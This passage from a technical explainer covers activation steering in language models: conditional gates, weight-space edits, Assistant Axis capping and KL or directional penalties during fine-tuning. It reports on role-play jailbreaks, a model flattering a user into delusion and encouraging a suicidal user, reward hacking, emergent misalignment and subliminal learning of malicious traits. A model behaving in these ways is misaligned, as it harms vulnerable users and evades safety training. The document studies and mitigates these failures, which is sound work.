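For comparison, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. So the gated models were about as selective, with no change to their weights.

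Conditions can also be combined into rules. With separate condition directions for hate speech and legal questions, the model can refuse a prompt that meets either condition. Reversing a comparison lets a health assistant refuse every prompt that does *not* look like a health question. With a rule of this kind, the model also refused prompts on subjects absent from the training data, such as gambling and financial advice. The rule worked better when the permitted subject was far in meaning from the others. Lee and colleagues could confine a model to hate speech more cleanly than to legal opinions, presumably because legal questions look more like ordinary ones. In most categories, the gate also worked better than a prompt telling the model which subject to stick to.

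### Misses and false alarms

An on/off gate is a classifier that sorts activations into those that get steered and those that don't, and it can make two kinds of error. In a miss, the gate stays off when the condition holds, and the model behaves as it would without steering. In a false alarm, the gate turns on for an ordinary prompt and does as much harm there as constant steering would. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

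The refusal rates give a rough idea of how common these errors were. With CAST, Qwen 1.5 Chat still answered about 42 of the 450 harmful prompts and refused 11 of the 500 harmless ones. The 11 were probably all false alarms, since the model refused no harmless prompts without CAST. The 42 are harder to interpret, because the gate may have opened for some of them without the push producing a refusal.

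How much the errors matter depends on how often the condition really holds. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates for Qwen 1.5 Chat, it would refuse 91 of the harmful prompts and 218 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about seven in ten refusals would be mistakes. Lee and colleagues tuned the threshold on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which suits a test set better than a service where nearly all prompts are harmless. A stricter threshold would reduce mistaken refusals but let more harmful prompts through.

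### Strength that grows with distance

A switch also treats nearly identical activations very differently. In the example above, a similarity of 0.49 gets no push and one of 0.51 gets the full push. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, avoid this jump by making the push proportional to how far the activation is past the threshold. Their method, MERA, also has a different aim, which is to make a model give fewer wrong answers.

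At each layer, they train a linear probe with weights w to predict the model's error from its activation. The error is one minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so the training questions need known answers. MERA then looks for the shortest push that brings the predicted error, w·h, down to a limit α (here a limit rather than a strength). If w·h is already at or below α, the push is zero. Otherwise it is

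push = ((α − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The activations with a predicted error of exactly α form a flat boundary, and this push takes the activation straight to it.

For example, let w be (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and let the limit on predicted error be 0.5. The activation (1, 0) has a predicted error of 0.3, so MERA doesn't change it. The activation (2, 0) has a predicted error of 0.6, so MERA moves it a distance of 0.2. The activation (2, 0.5) has a predicted error of 0.8, so MERA moves it a distance of 0.6 to (1.64, 0.02), where the predicted error is 0.5. Activation capping, covered in the next section, applies the same kind of limit to a single trait direction.

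The predicted error may fall without the real error falling, so Hedström and colleagues choose the limit on a separate set of questions with known answers. They try ten limits and accept one only if accuracy rises by more than

b = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2N) )

where K is the number of limits tried, N is the number of questions and δ is the accepted risk of being fooled by chance. With ten limits, a risk of 1% and 250 questions, accuracy would have to rise by more than 12 percentage points. If no limit passes, MERA does not steer that task at all. They prove that a limit chosen this way brings a genuine improvement with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the questions are independent samples from the same source. The guarantee concerns average accuracy on that kind of question, and a particular answer can still change from right to wrong.

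The experimenters tested MERA on six small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and scored each method by the share of errors it removed. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% scores 0.5 because it removes half the errors. If a method lowers accuracy, its score is minus the share of correct answers lost, so −1 means accuracy fell to zero. MERA's best scores were 0.87 on spam detection, 0.70 on judging sentiment and 0.53 on yes/no questions. A constant push along the difference of means between the 100 highest-error and 100 lowest-error examples scored between −0.06 and 0.18 on the yes/no questions. A constant push along the weights of another probe gave erratic results. On spam detection with one Llama model, it scored 0.88 when the experimenters read the answer from the last token of the prompt and −1 when they read it from the text the model then wrote.

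MERA mostly had no effect on MMLU. Hedström and colleagues report 24 results, covering six models, two levels of difficulty and two ways of reading the answer. Nineteen were 0.00, two were −0.01 and three were gains, the largest 0.33. This fits the argument that steering can bring out an answer the model already partly favours but cannot supply a missing fact. Spam detection has only two possible answers, and a model that chooses one too often can improve a lot by choosing it less.

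### A soft gate, and how the gates compare

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues take the strength from a probability. Their method, DSAS, trains a probe at each layer to tell unwanted text, such as toxic sentences, from neutral text. For each token, the probe gives a probability p that the activation belongs to the unwanted kind, and the result is a blend of the original and steered activations:

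h_new = (1 − p) h + p × steered(h)

When the probe returns a probability of 0.9, the activation gets 90% of the change. If a probe learns nothing and returns 0.5 for every token, every activation gets half of the change. Scaling the change this way works with any steering method, and 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences were enough to train the probes.

To compare gates, they adjusted the strength of each method to make the output as non-toxic as possible within a fixed budget of damage. MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3%, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%. The comparison also included *AlphaSteer* (2025), which learns a matrix that turns each activation into its own push, under the constraint that ordinary prompts should produce almost none. The table gives the toxicity of the models' completions:

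| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Constant push | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| Constant push with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

Within this budget, the three older gates beat the constant push in only four of nine comparisons. On Gemma 2, CAST left three times as much toxicity as steering with no gate, so a gate that misses too much can be worse than none. The comparison somewhat favours DSAS, because its developers ran it and because MERA and AlphaSteer were originally designed for other purposes. But the constant push is the same in both rows where it appears, and adding the DSAS gate improved its results on all three models.

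### A gate for each coordinate

CAST and DSAS control how much of the push to apply, but the push always changes every coordinate of the activation. GAPS (Fereidouni and colleagues, September 2026) also selects which coordinates to change, by applying two tests to each one.

The separability test is run once, in advance, to check whether the coordinate differs reliably between unwanted and wanted examples. It uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unwanted example has a higher value than a randomly chosen wanted one. A coordinate that carries no information scores 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, GAPS keeps only coordinates that score below about 0.39 or above about 0.61, thresholds that are seven standard deviations from chance.

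The posterior test happens at every token. GAPS models the coordinate's values in each set of examples as a bell curve and asks which curve better explains the current value. Suppose a coordinate averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with the same spread in both. A current value of 1.4 is closer to the toxic average, so GAPS steers the coordinate. At 0.6 it would leave the coordinate alone, even if the rest of the activation looked toxic. The full rule is

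change in coordinate d = α × g(h) × s_d × p_d(h) × v_d

where g(h) is the gate from CAST or DSAS, and s_d and p_d(h) are 1 if the coordinate passes the separability and posterior tests and 0 if it fails.

Fereidouni and colleagues used the same budget for perplexity and a similar one for MMLU. Without steering, 6.5% of completions from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 were toxic. CAST lowered this to 3.7%, and adding GAPS lowered it to 2.1%. DSAS lowered it to 3.5% alone and to 0.5% with GAPS. On the smaller Qwen-3, adding GAPS took CAST from 3.6% to 2.1% and DSAS from 4.1% to 2.3%. The gains were smaller in another task, where the models had to avoid everyday concepts such as "baby" or "church". For Qwen-3 with CAST, adding GAPS reduced how often the concepts appeared from 67% to 61% of the rate without steering.

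Most of the benefit came from the posterior test, which checks whether a coordinate is reflecting toxicity at that moment. It beat the separability test, which checks only whether the coordinate can reflect toxicity, in seven of eight comparisons. The posterior test assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common, so it would raise too many false alarms in a service where most text is harmless. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the assumed share of toxic text in that case, but they did not test this.

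GAPS works, which is a little surprising because single coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Its success shows that these coordinates carry useful evidence about a concept, but not that any one of them represents the concept.

### Gates that learn to work together

Someone may want a model to answer in Arabic, formally and without toxic language. Adding three constant pushes tends to go wrong, because each one changes the activations that the others act on. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, train the gates together so that each can adjust to the rest. They build on the method from *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, in which the strength at each layer is

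strength = w·h + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. There is no threshold, and the strength can change sign. If w is (0.5, −1) and b is 1, the activation (4, 1) gets a push of 2 along the direction, and the activation (2, 3) gets a push of 1 the opposite way.

Training adjusts w and b so that the steered model gives a higher probability to texts that show the wanted behaviour. The language model and the directions stay fixed. A penalty keeps the strength near the best constant value, because the gates otherwise tend to shrink until they have almost no effect. To combine gates, Gurgurov and colleagues first train them separately, then continue training with all the pushes switched on.

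The experiments covered 126 combinations of a language and a behaviour on nine models. The score, out of 100, is a harmonic mean of how well the output matched each target and how relevant it was, so one bad component pulls the whole score down. Jointly trained gates averaged 82.5. Training the second gate while holding the first fixed gave 78.3, asking for the same things in the prompt gave 72.4, and combining separately trained gates gave 64.8. Constant pushes gave 49.6 overall and 26.5 in Arabic. Two other published methods for combining behaviours, ORBIT and K-Steering, averaged 48.2 and 43.2.

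The gates also did less damage to knowledge than constant steering did. On two Llama models, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with a pair of jointly trained gates and 41.6% with a pair of constant pushes. The gates' loss of nearly seven points is still considerable.

Gurgurov and colleagues steered toward both ends of each of the seven traits, including truthfulness on TruthfulQA. In their average of 82.5, making answers untruthful therefore counts as much as making them truthful. A well-trained gate makes steering more precise, but whoever chooses the training texts decides which behavior it targets.

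### Gates inside the weights

The gates so far need extra code that runs alongside the model, but a gate can also be built into the model's own weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a widely read paper from November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra's edits, which turned out to include such a gate, changed 0.016% of the weights and raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%.

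Qwen's main problem was getting stuck repeating itself. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, notes that 93% of Qwen's answers on MATH-500 hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra used short synthetic texts with and without repetition to look for a direction in the activations that was associated with looping. It then subtracted this direction from the output weights of 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19. After this change, which visitors can inspect in TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, 33% of answers hit the limit.

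Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit is a form of gated steering. The reason lies in how a layer's small network produces its output. Each neuron i in it computes a number aᵢ, which says how strongly it is firing, and adds aᵢ times a fixed vector uᵢ to the residual stream. Suppose an editor subtracts a multiple kᵢ of the direction d from each uᵢ. The layer now adds

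(a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …) − (k₁a₁ + k₂a₂ + …) d

The first bracket is what the layer added before the edit. The rest is a push against d, and its strength depends linearly on how strongly the edited neurons fire. With two edited neurons and both multiples equal to 0.5, firing levels of 2 and 4 give a push of 3. If neither neuron fires, there is no push. Li and colleagues had noted that their constant push toward truthful answers could be written into the weights, and this edit writes a gated push into the weights.

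Takehi and colleagues presented the edit as a new way of programming networks, in which language models reason directly about weights. Wang and colleagues see it as a clever use of a known technique, steering. Treating it as steering let them make the edit more effective by keeping Astra's direction and training the weights that set the strength. They also found that the short synthetic texts gave a better direction than Qwen's real loops did.

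The edit added no mathematical knowledge. Astra made no meaningful improvement when it tried the same task on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Barry relays the explanation that such an edit can remove an obstacle that hides an ability but cannot add one the model lacks. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that the size of the gain also depends on the starting point, since an audit found that changing Qwen's settings recovers much of the lost performance.

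The formula above also describes ordinary, unedited neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The neuron's output weights are the direction, and its firing level is the gate. On this view, a model contains many gated steering vectors before anyone tries to steer it. Shone and Dunlap found that pushing along neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

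*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the output toward the name "John" when the prompt is about either the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. "John" is the expected answer in both cases, but the neuron only promotes a word in response to a context. It would promote "John" just as readily if training had linked the name to a context where it was the wrong answer.

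### Gates for questions the model can't answer

A gate could make false answers rarer by steering the model to admit ignorance only when it doesn't know the answer. According to *Dr. No* (2026), which steers models that answer questions about images, constant steering can create a general bias toward refusing and lower accuracy on questions the model could have answered. The paper instead uses a soft gate that reads a few features associated with abstaining. The gate's midpoint is halfway between the typical readings for questions the model should decline and questions it should answer.

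*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures what a gate adds in this setting. The experimenters steered three models toward answering "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions. In one version, they steered only when a probe predicted that the model could not reach the right answer. With side effects held equal, this gated steering turned more of the models' uncertain errors into abstentions than constant steering did. The share of these errors that became abstentions rose by 29 percentage points with the gate and 25 without it for a Llama model, 25 and 12 for a Qwen model, and 17 and 15 for a Gemma model.

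Each of these abstentions removes a false answer without supplying a true one. The probe caught uncertain errors more often than confident ones, by 21 to 32 points, and it separated the two kinds of error no better than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word. Confident errors, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, would therefore be among the most likely to get past such a gate.

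## Holding a model near its default persona

A chat model usually writes as a helpful and rather formal assistant. It can write as a pirate or a ghost on request, and it sometimes slips out of the assistant character without being asked. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that shows how close a model is to its usual character. They built a gate, called activation capping, that pushes an activation back toward that character only when it has moved too far away. On prompts that tell models to play harmful characters, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The method uses no information about which statements are true, so it can correct only the false answers that a model gives because it is out of character.

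### Turning 275 roles into one direction

Lu and colleagues used a language model to help draw up a list of 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, standing instructions placed before a conversation. Under each prompt, they asked the model being studied the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The answers should depend on character, as with a question about how one views people who take credit for others' work. For comparison, they collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from the model as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none.

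They did this with the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model classified each answer as full, partial or no role-play, and they discarded the answers with none. For each role, they then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for full and partial role-play, so a role could produce two vectors. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

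Principal component analysis showed the line along which these vectors varied most, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along this line were almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The model's default answers fell very near the consultants' end of this line, but somewhere in the middle on the other main components.

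This suggested a simpler way to define the direction. At each layer, Lu and colleagues computed

axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the fully played roles

This axis is also a difference of means, but one end represents a particular character and the other a blend of hundreds of unrelated ones.

To check that the axis affects behavior, the researchers pushed activations along it while asking the models about themselves. Qwen, told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, normally answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, poetic prose.

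Part of the axis seems to form before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no assistant training. Steering them toward the Assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists, consultants and similar professionals, and less likely to mention a religious purpose.

### How conversations move a model

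Lu and colleagues next measured models' positions on the axis during longer conversations. They had other language models play the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. At each turn, they averaged the activations over the model's answer and projected the result onto the axis.

In coding conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved well away from it, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. This happened with all three models, whichever of three language models played the user. The models differed in some ways. For example, Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, and Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations.

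A model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the latest message than on its previous position, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual movement. Lu and colleagues could use the content of that message alone to predict 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept models near the Assistant end. Models moved away when users disclosed distress, asked for writing in a particular voice, or demanded to know what being a model feels like.

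In one conversation, Qwen had agreed to play a broker of inside information and was giving unethical advice, but its activations returned to the Assistant's range after the user made several ordinary requests for explanations. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

A model's persona may be less stable during coding than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions where the models acted as agents. Some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they identified themselves. A single reminder message largely restored the intended manner. This is much simpler than changing activations, and it also works on models whose activations are not public.

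### The capping rule

Activation capping sets a lower limit on the projection along the axis. If h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one and τ is the limit, the rule is

h_new = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The term h·v − τ is the projection minus the limit. If the projection is above the limit, the term is positive, so the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is below the limit, the term is negative, and subtracting it moves the activation toward the Assistant by the shortfall.

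Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the limit is 3:

| Activation | Projection | Projection minus limit | Minimum of that and 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | (1.48, 2.64) |
| (5, 1) | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0 | (5, 1) |

The first activation now has a projection of exactly 3, and its component perpendicular to the axis is unchanged. MERA, from the previous section, applies the same kind of correction to a predicted error.

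Lu and colleagues call their rule "capping", which is slightly confusing because it sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "cap" only for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one, so by that usage their rule is a floor. Replacing the minimum with a maximum in their formula gives an upper limit.

### Choosing the limit and the layers

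Lu and colleagues chose the limit from the projections of 912,000 answers, some from the default Assistant and some from models playing characters. They tried limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving ability. It was also close to the average projection of the Assistant's own answers, so the limit is a typical value for normal behavior even though the data included role-play.

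The 25th percentile seems oddly low for the average Assistant answer on a scale where the Assistant is supposed to be near the top. The percentiles were probably counted from the other end. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) reuses the released settings for Qwen and describes a direction that points toward role-play, with an upper limit on it. On that scale, the lowest quarter of answers is the most Assistant-like.

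If so, the limit is fairly strict. About three quarters of the calibration answers would fall below it, as would roughly half of the Assistant's own. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behavior unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues applied the cap, it changed 32 to 43% of the activations they checked during writing. Further training had moved most of their models away from the Assistant end, so the share would probably be lower for an unmodified model. But correcting a third of positions, even slightly, is still frequent intervention.

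Capping the activation at a single layer did too little, presumably because later layers can move it away again. Lu and colleagues tried ranges of adjacent layers and chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They applied the cap at every token.

### What capping changed

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Each told the model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request, then made the request. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts. They gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the requests when the characters were left out.

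Capping reduced harmful answers in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Either reduction leaves many harmful answers. If a model gave harmful answers to 80% of the prompts, it would still give them to 32% after a 60% reduction.

The four tests of ability were IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8k (school mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). With the best settings, performance did not fall overall, and some scores rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and tests, so the results are probably a little better than they would be on new jailbreaks and tests.

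Capping along the first principal component of the roles, a direction similar to the axis, reduced harmful answers less than capping along the axis itself.

MMLU Pro and GSM8k questions have right and wrong answers, so scores on them measure whether a model's answers are true. The results suggest that capping did little damage to the models' ability to answer, but there is no sign that it corrected many mistakes. This is unsurprising, because bounded tasks such as exam questions keep a model near the Assistant end even without capping.

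The effect on the model's claims was larger in conversations that had drifted. In one case study, a simulated user talked to Qwen about AI consciousness and came to believe that they were developing a new theory of it. Qwen's replies were hedged at first. The user kept objecting to the hedging, and Qwen's activations moved away from the Assistant end. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." It later called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

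Lu and colleagues then replayed the same user messages with capping, and Qwen kept hedging about AI consciousness and did not endorse the user's beliefs. They consider hedging better than flatly denying that an AI could have experiences. They attribute the uncapped answers to flattery. In other case studies, capping stopped Llama from encouraging a suicidal user and led Qwen to suggest that an isolated user seek support from other people.

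Each of these examples is a single conversation, and the user's messages in the replay were responses to the uncapped model. A real user who kept getting hedged answers from the capped model might have changed the subject or pushed harder.

### What the axis measures

Distance from the Assistant predicts harmful answers only moderately well. Lu and colleagues began 2,750 conversations by giving Qwen and the other models a role and an unrelated question. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The projection during the opening correlated with the rate of harmful answers that followed at 0.39 to 0.52, and so accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the role. Models playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than models playing an angel, although the two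 roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

A projection is a single number, so it can't capture that difference. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the example above, the activations (5, 0) and (1, 3) both have a projection of 3, although they are 5 units apart. A cap at 3 would leave both unchanged. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so they can differ in many more ways without changing the projection. A distance limit, covered in the next section, would restrict movement in every direction.

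Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line probably cannot capture everything about the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction for the Assistant persona.

Moving a model back toward the Assistant along the axis should make some false statements rarer. These include the claim to have been born in São Paulo, which the model produces because it has taken on a human character, and the flattering statements in the conversation about AI consciousness. But a false statement can also be in character for the Assistant. If the model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will output that answer as a calm and professional assistant too.

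Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, research papers and forum threads about why people use AI assistants. Most users wanted to help others in one version of this material and to exploit them in another. All the copies moved away from the original model along the Assistant Axis, and the copy trained on material about exploitative users moved furthest.

They then applied the released cap and asked multiple-choice questions about users. The copy trained on an account of users as helpful gave the answers from its training material an average probability of 0.9999, and the copy trained on an account of users as exploitative gave the answers from its own material an average of 0.9691. Capping left these probabilities essentially unchanged. The two accounts contradict each other, so at least one of the capped models gave high probability to false answers. The cap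 worked as intended, holding the projections they checked to within 0.39 units of the limit.

Before adding the cap, Kumar and colleagues had also applied a truth probe based on the method of Bürger and colleagues. The probe rated the claims in each copy's training material as more true than the competing claims. If the probe is right, the models were answering honestly, and there was no reason to expect that moving them closer to the Assistant would change their answers.

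Capping did not remove the effect on behavior either. In a game where the model decides how much of $10 to send to another player, the copy trained on helpful users sent $1.77 more on average than the copy trained on exploitative users. With capping, the gap grew to $2.26.

Other experiments suggest that models represent a character's opinions separately from the truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) had models play people from earlier periods and compared false statements that people of the period believed with false statements they did not believe, judging falsehood by today's standards. A probe told the two kinds apart with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). The truth probe rated both kinds far below true statements. The first probe's direction is not the Assistant Axis, so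 the evidence is indirect, but it fits with Kumar and colleagues' finding that a persona can change without changing the model's beliefs.

### Other languages, and use outside the laboratory

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) independently rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B using only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. A constant push toward the Assistant also reduced harmful answers to a role-playing jailbreak from 51% to 23% across nine languages. This supports the claim that the direction affects harmful behavior, but it doesn't test the figure of nearly 60% for capping.

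The same study found a serious problem with using the English limit for every language. Yoo and colleagues extracted an axis in each of 30 other languages, and its similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. The model's default state was above the English limit only in English. In every other language, the cap would therefore alter the model's ordinary answers, most of all in languages with little text on the web. They suggest that each language may need its own limit.

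Of the 30 other languages, Chinese had the default state closest to the English Assistant end. But Yoo and colleagues note earlier research finding that Qwen3 models sometimes answer falsely in Chinese on politically sensitive topics, even though they retain the correct information. The default state comes from everyday questions, so it doesn't show where the model sits on the axis when it gives those false answers. However, a model can be close to the Assistant in general and still answer dishonestly on particular subjects. If its training as an assistant taught it those answers, holding it closer to the Assistant could make them more likely.

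No lab appears to have said that it uses activation capping in a released product. Anthropic has a public demo where visitors can chat with a standard model and a capped one, and it calls the research an early step. Lu and colleagues list using capping in production as an open challenge. They tested it only on non-frontier open models that were not using step-by-step reasoning, so its effect on the models most people use is unknown.

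## Limiting distance from a reference model

A distance limit discourages a model from moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the same model before its latest round of training. It restricts change in every direction, whereas capping restricts change along only one. Developers have used such limits for years to stop further training from spoiling a language model. A distance limit needs no information about which changes are good, so it preserves whatever the reference model does, including its false answers.

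### Three distances

The simplest measure of distance from the reference model compares the two models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. If one weight changes by 3, another by 4 and the rest not at all, the distance is 5. This distance can be computed without running either model on text, but it is a poor guide to how much behavior changes, because a small change in some weights can affect behavior more than a large change in others.

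Measuring the distance between two models' activations requires running the same text through both. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested one such measure, called LDIFS. It joins each model's activations from every fifth layer, at every token, into one vector and takes the squared distance between the two vectors.

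The most common measure compares output probabilities. If the trained model gives an output x the probability P(x) and the reference gives it Q(x), the KL divergence is the sum over all outputs

KL = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose the reference model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%. If training changes this to 70% and 30%, the KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. If training instead changes it to 50% and 50%, the KL divergence is about 0.020. The first change makes the model more accurate and the second makes it less accurate, but the two distances are almost the same. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) likewise warns people who monitor training that a higher KL divergence means "more changed", not better or worse.

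### How a penalty enters training

Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the training task. A distance penalty adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance

The constant λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes distance from the reference. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is 0 in the reference, and the task loss is (w − 10)². The task loss alone is lowest at w = 10. With a penalty of λw², the total is lowest at w = 10/(1 + λ), which is 5 if λ is 1 and 2 if λ is 4. A task loss that favors a change more strongly will move the model further at the same λ, so the penalty does not set a strict limit on distance.

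Kaczér and colleagues computed their KL penalty by running each training text through both models and comparing the probabilities. When training adds a small set of new weights, called an adapter, to a frozen model, switching the adapter off gives the reference model, so there is no need to store a second copy.

KL penalties are best known from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader makes mistakes, and the model may learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often build the grader from the original model's answers, so it may become unreliable once the model writes very differently. Developers therefore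 subtract β × KL from the reward, where β plays the same role as λ.

### One direction or every direction

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first being its projection on a trait direction, and the reference activation is (3, 4). One control sets a floor of 2 on the first number, like the cap on the Assistant Axis. The other limits the distance from the reference to 3, moving any activation beyond that limit straight toward the reference until it is 3 away.

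| State | Trait projection | Distance from reference | With the floor | With the distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 4) | 1 | 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 4) |
| B: (3, 10) | 3 | 6 | (3, 10) | (3, 7) |

The floor corrects A, whose trait is too weak, and leaves B alone even though B has changed a great deal in another way. The distance limit instead corrects B and leaves A alone. It can also undo part of an improvement. A state at (8, 4) has much more of the wanted trait than the reference, but it is 5 units away, so the limit would pull it back to (6, 4).

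A distance limit restricts every trait somewhat, because an activation's projection onto a trait's direction can't change by more than the total distance. But the restriction is loose when activations contain many numbers. If ordinary learning shifts each of 4,096 numbers by 0.5, the total distance is 32. A limit that allows this would also allow a shift of 32 along a single harmful direction, which could be far more than is needed to cause harm.

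Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, compared the two kinds of control directly. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training texts that never mention it. The researchers told a teacher model to prefer owls, for example, or to be malicious, had it write sequences of numbers, and then trained a student model on them. Training on a malicious teacher's numbers raised the rate of malicious answers from 0% to 29.55% in a student based on Qwen2.5-7B.

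Their directional control tracks a single number c, which measures how far the student has drifted toward the trait. They compute c from changes in the probabilities that the student gives to a fixed set of answers, so the direction lies in the space of output probabilities rather than activations. The penalty applies only when c leaves a set band:

penalty = λ × [ max(c − upper, 0)² + max(lower − c, 0)² ]

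With a band from −0.5 to 0.5, a drift of 0.2 adds no penalty and a drift of 0.8 adds 0.09λ. This penalty reduced malicious answers to 6.45% and left accuracy on the number task unchanged. A KL penalty strong enough to match that reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, presumably because it also discouraged the changes the student needed to learn the task.

The directional penalty sometimes reduced task accuracy. In a Llama model, it cut the preference for owls from 17.8% to 0.6%, but accuracy on the number task fell by about 4 points. The penalty also requires someone to name the trait beforehand. Liu and colleagues list unknown traits as an open problem, along with the risk that a model trained for longer could learn the trait without using the monitored direction.

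Kaczér and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful advice. The table shows how often the model then gave misaligned answers to general questions. For the last column, they added an "evil" direction to the activations during training so that the weights would shift less in that direction.

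| Training data | No protection | Activation distance | KL penalty | "Evil" direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 26.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 20.2% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The KL penalty worked nearly as well as the direction, even though no one had to specify what it should target. The activation penalty had almost no effect. It may have been too weak, since it didn't slow harmless learning either.

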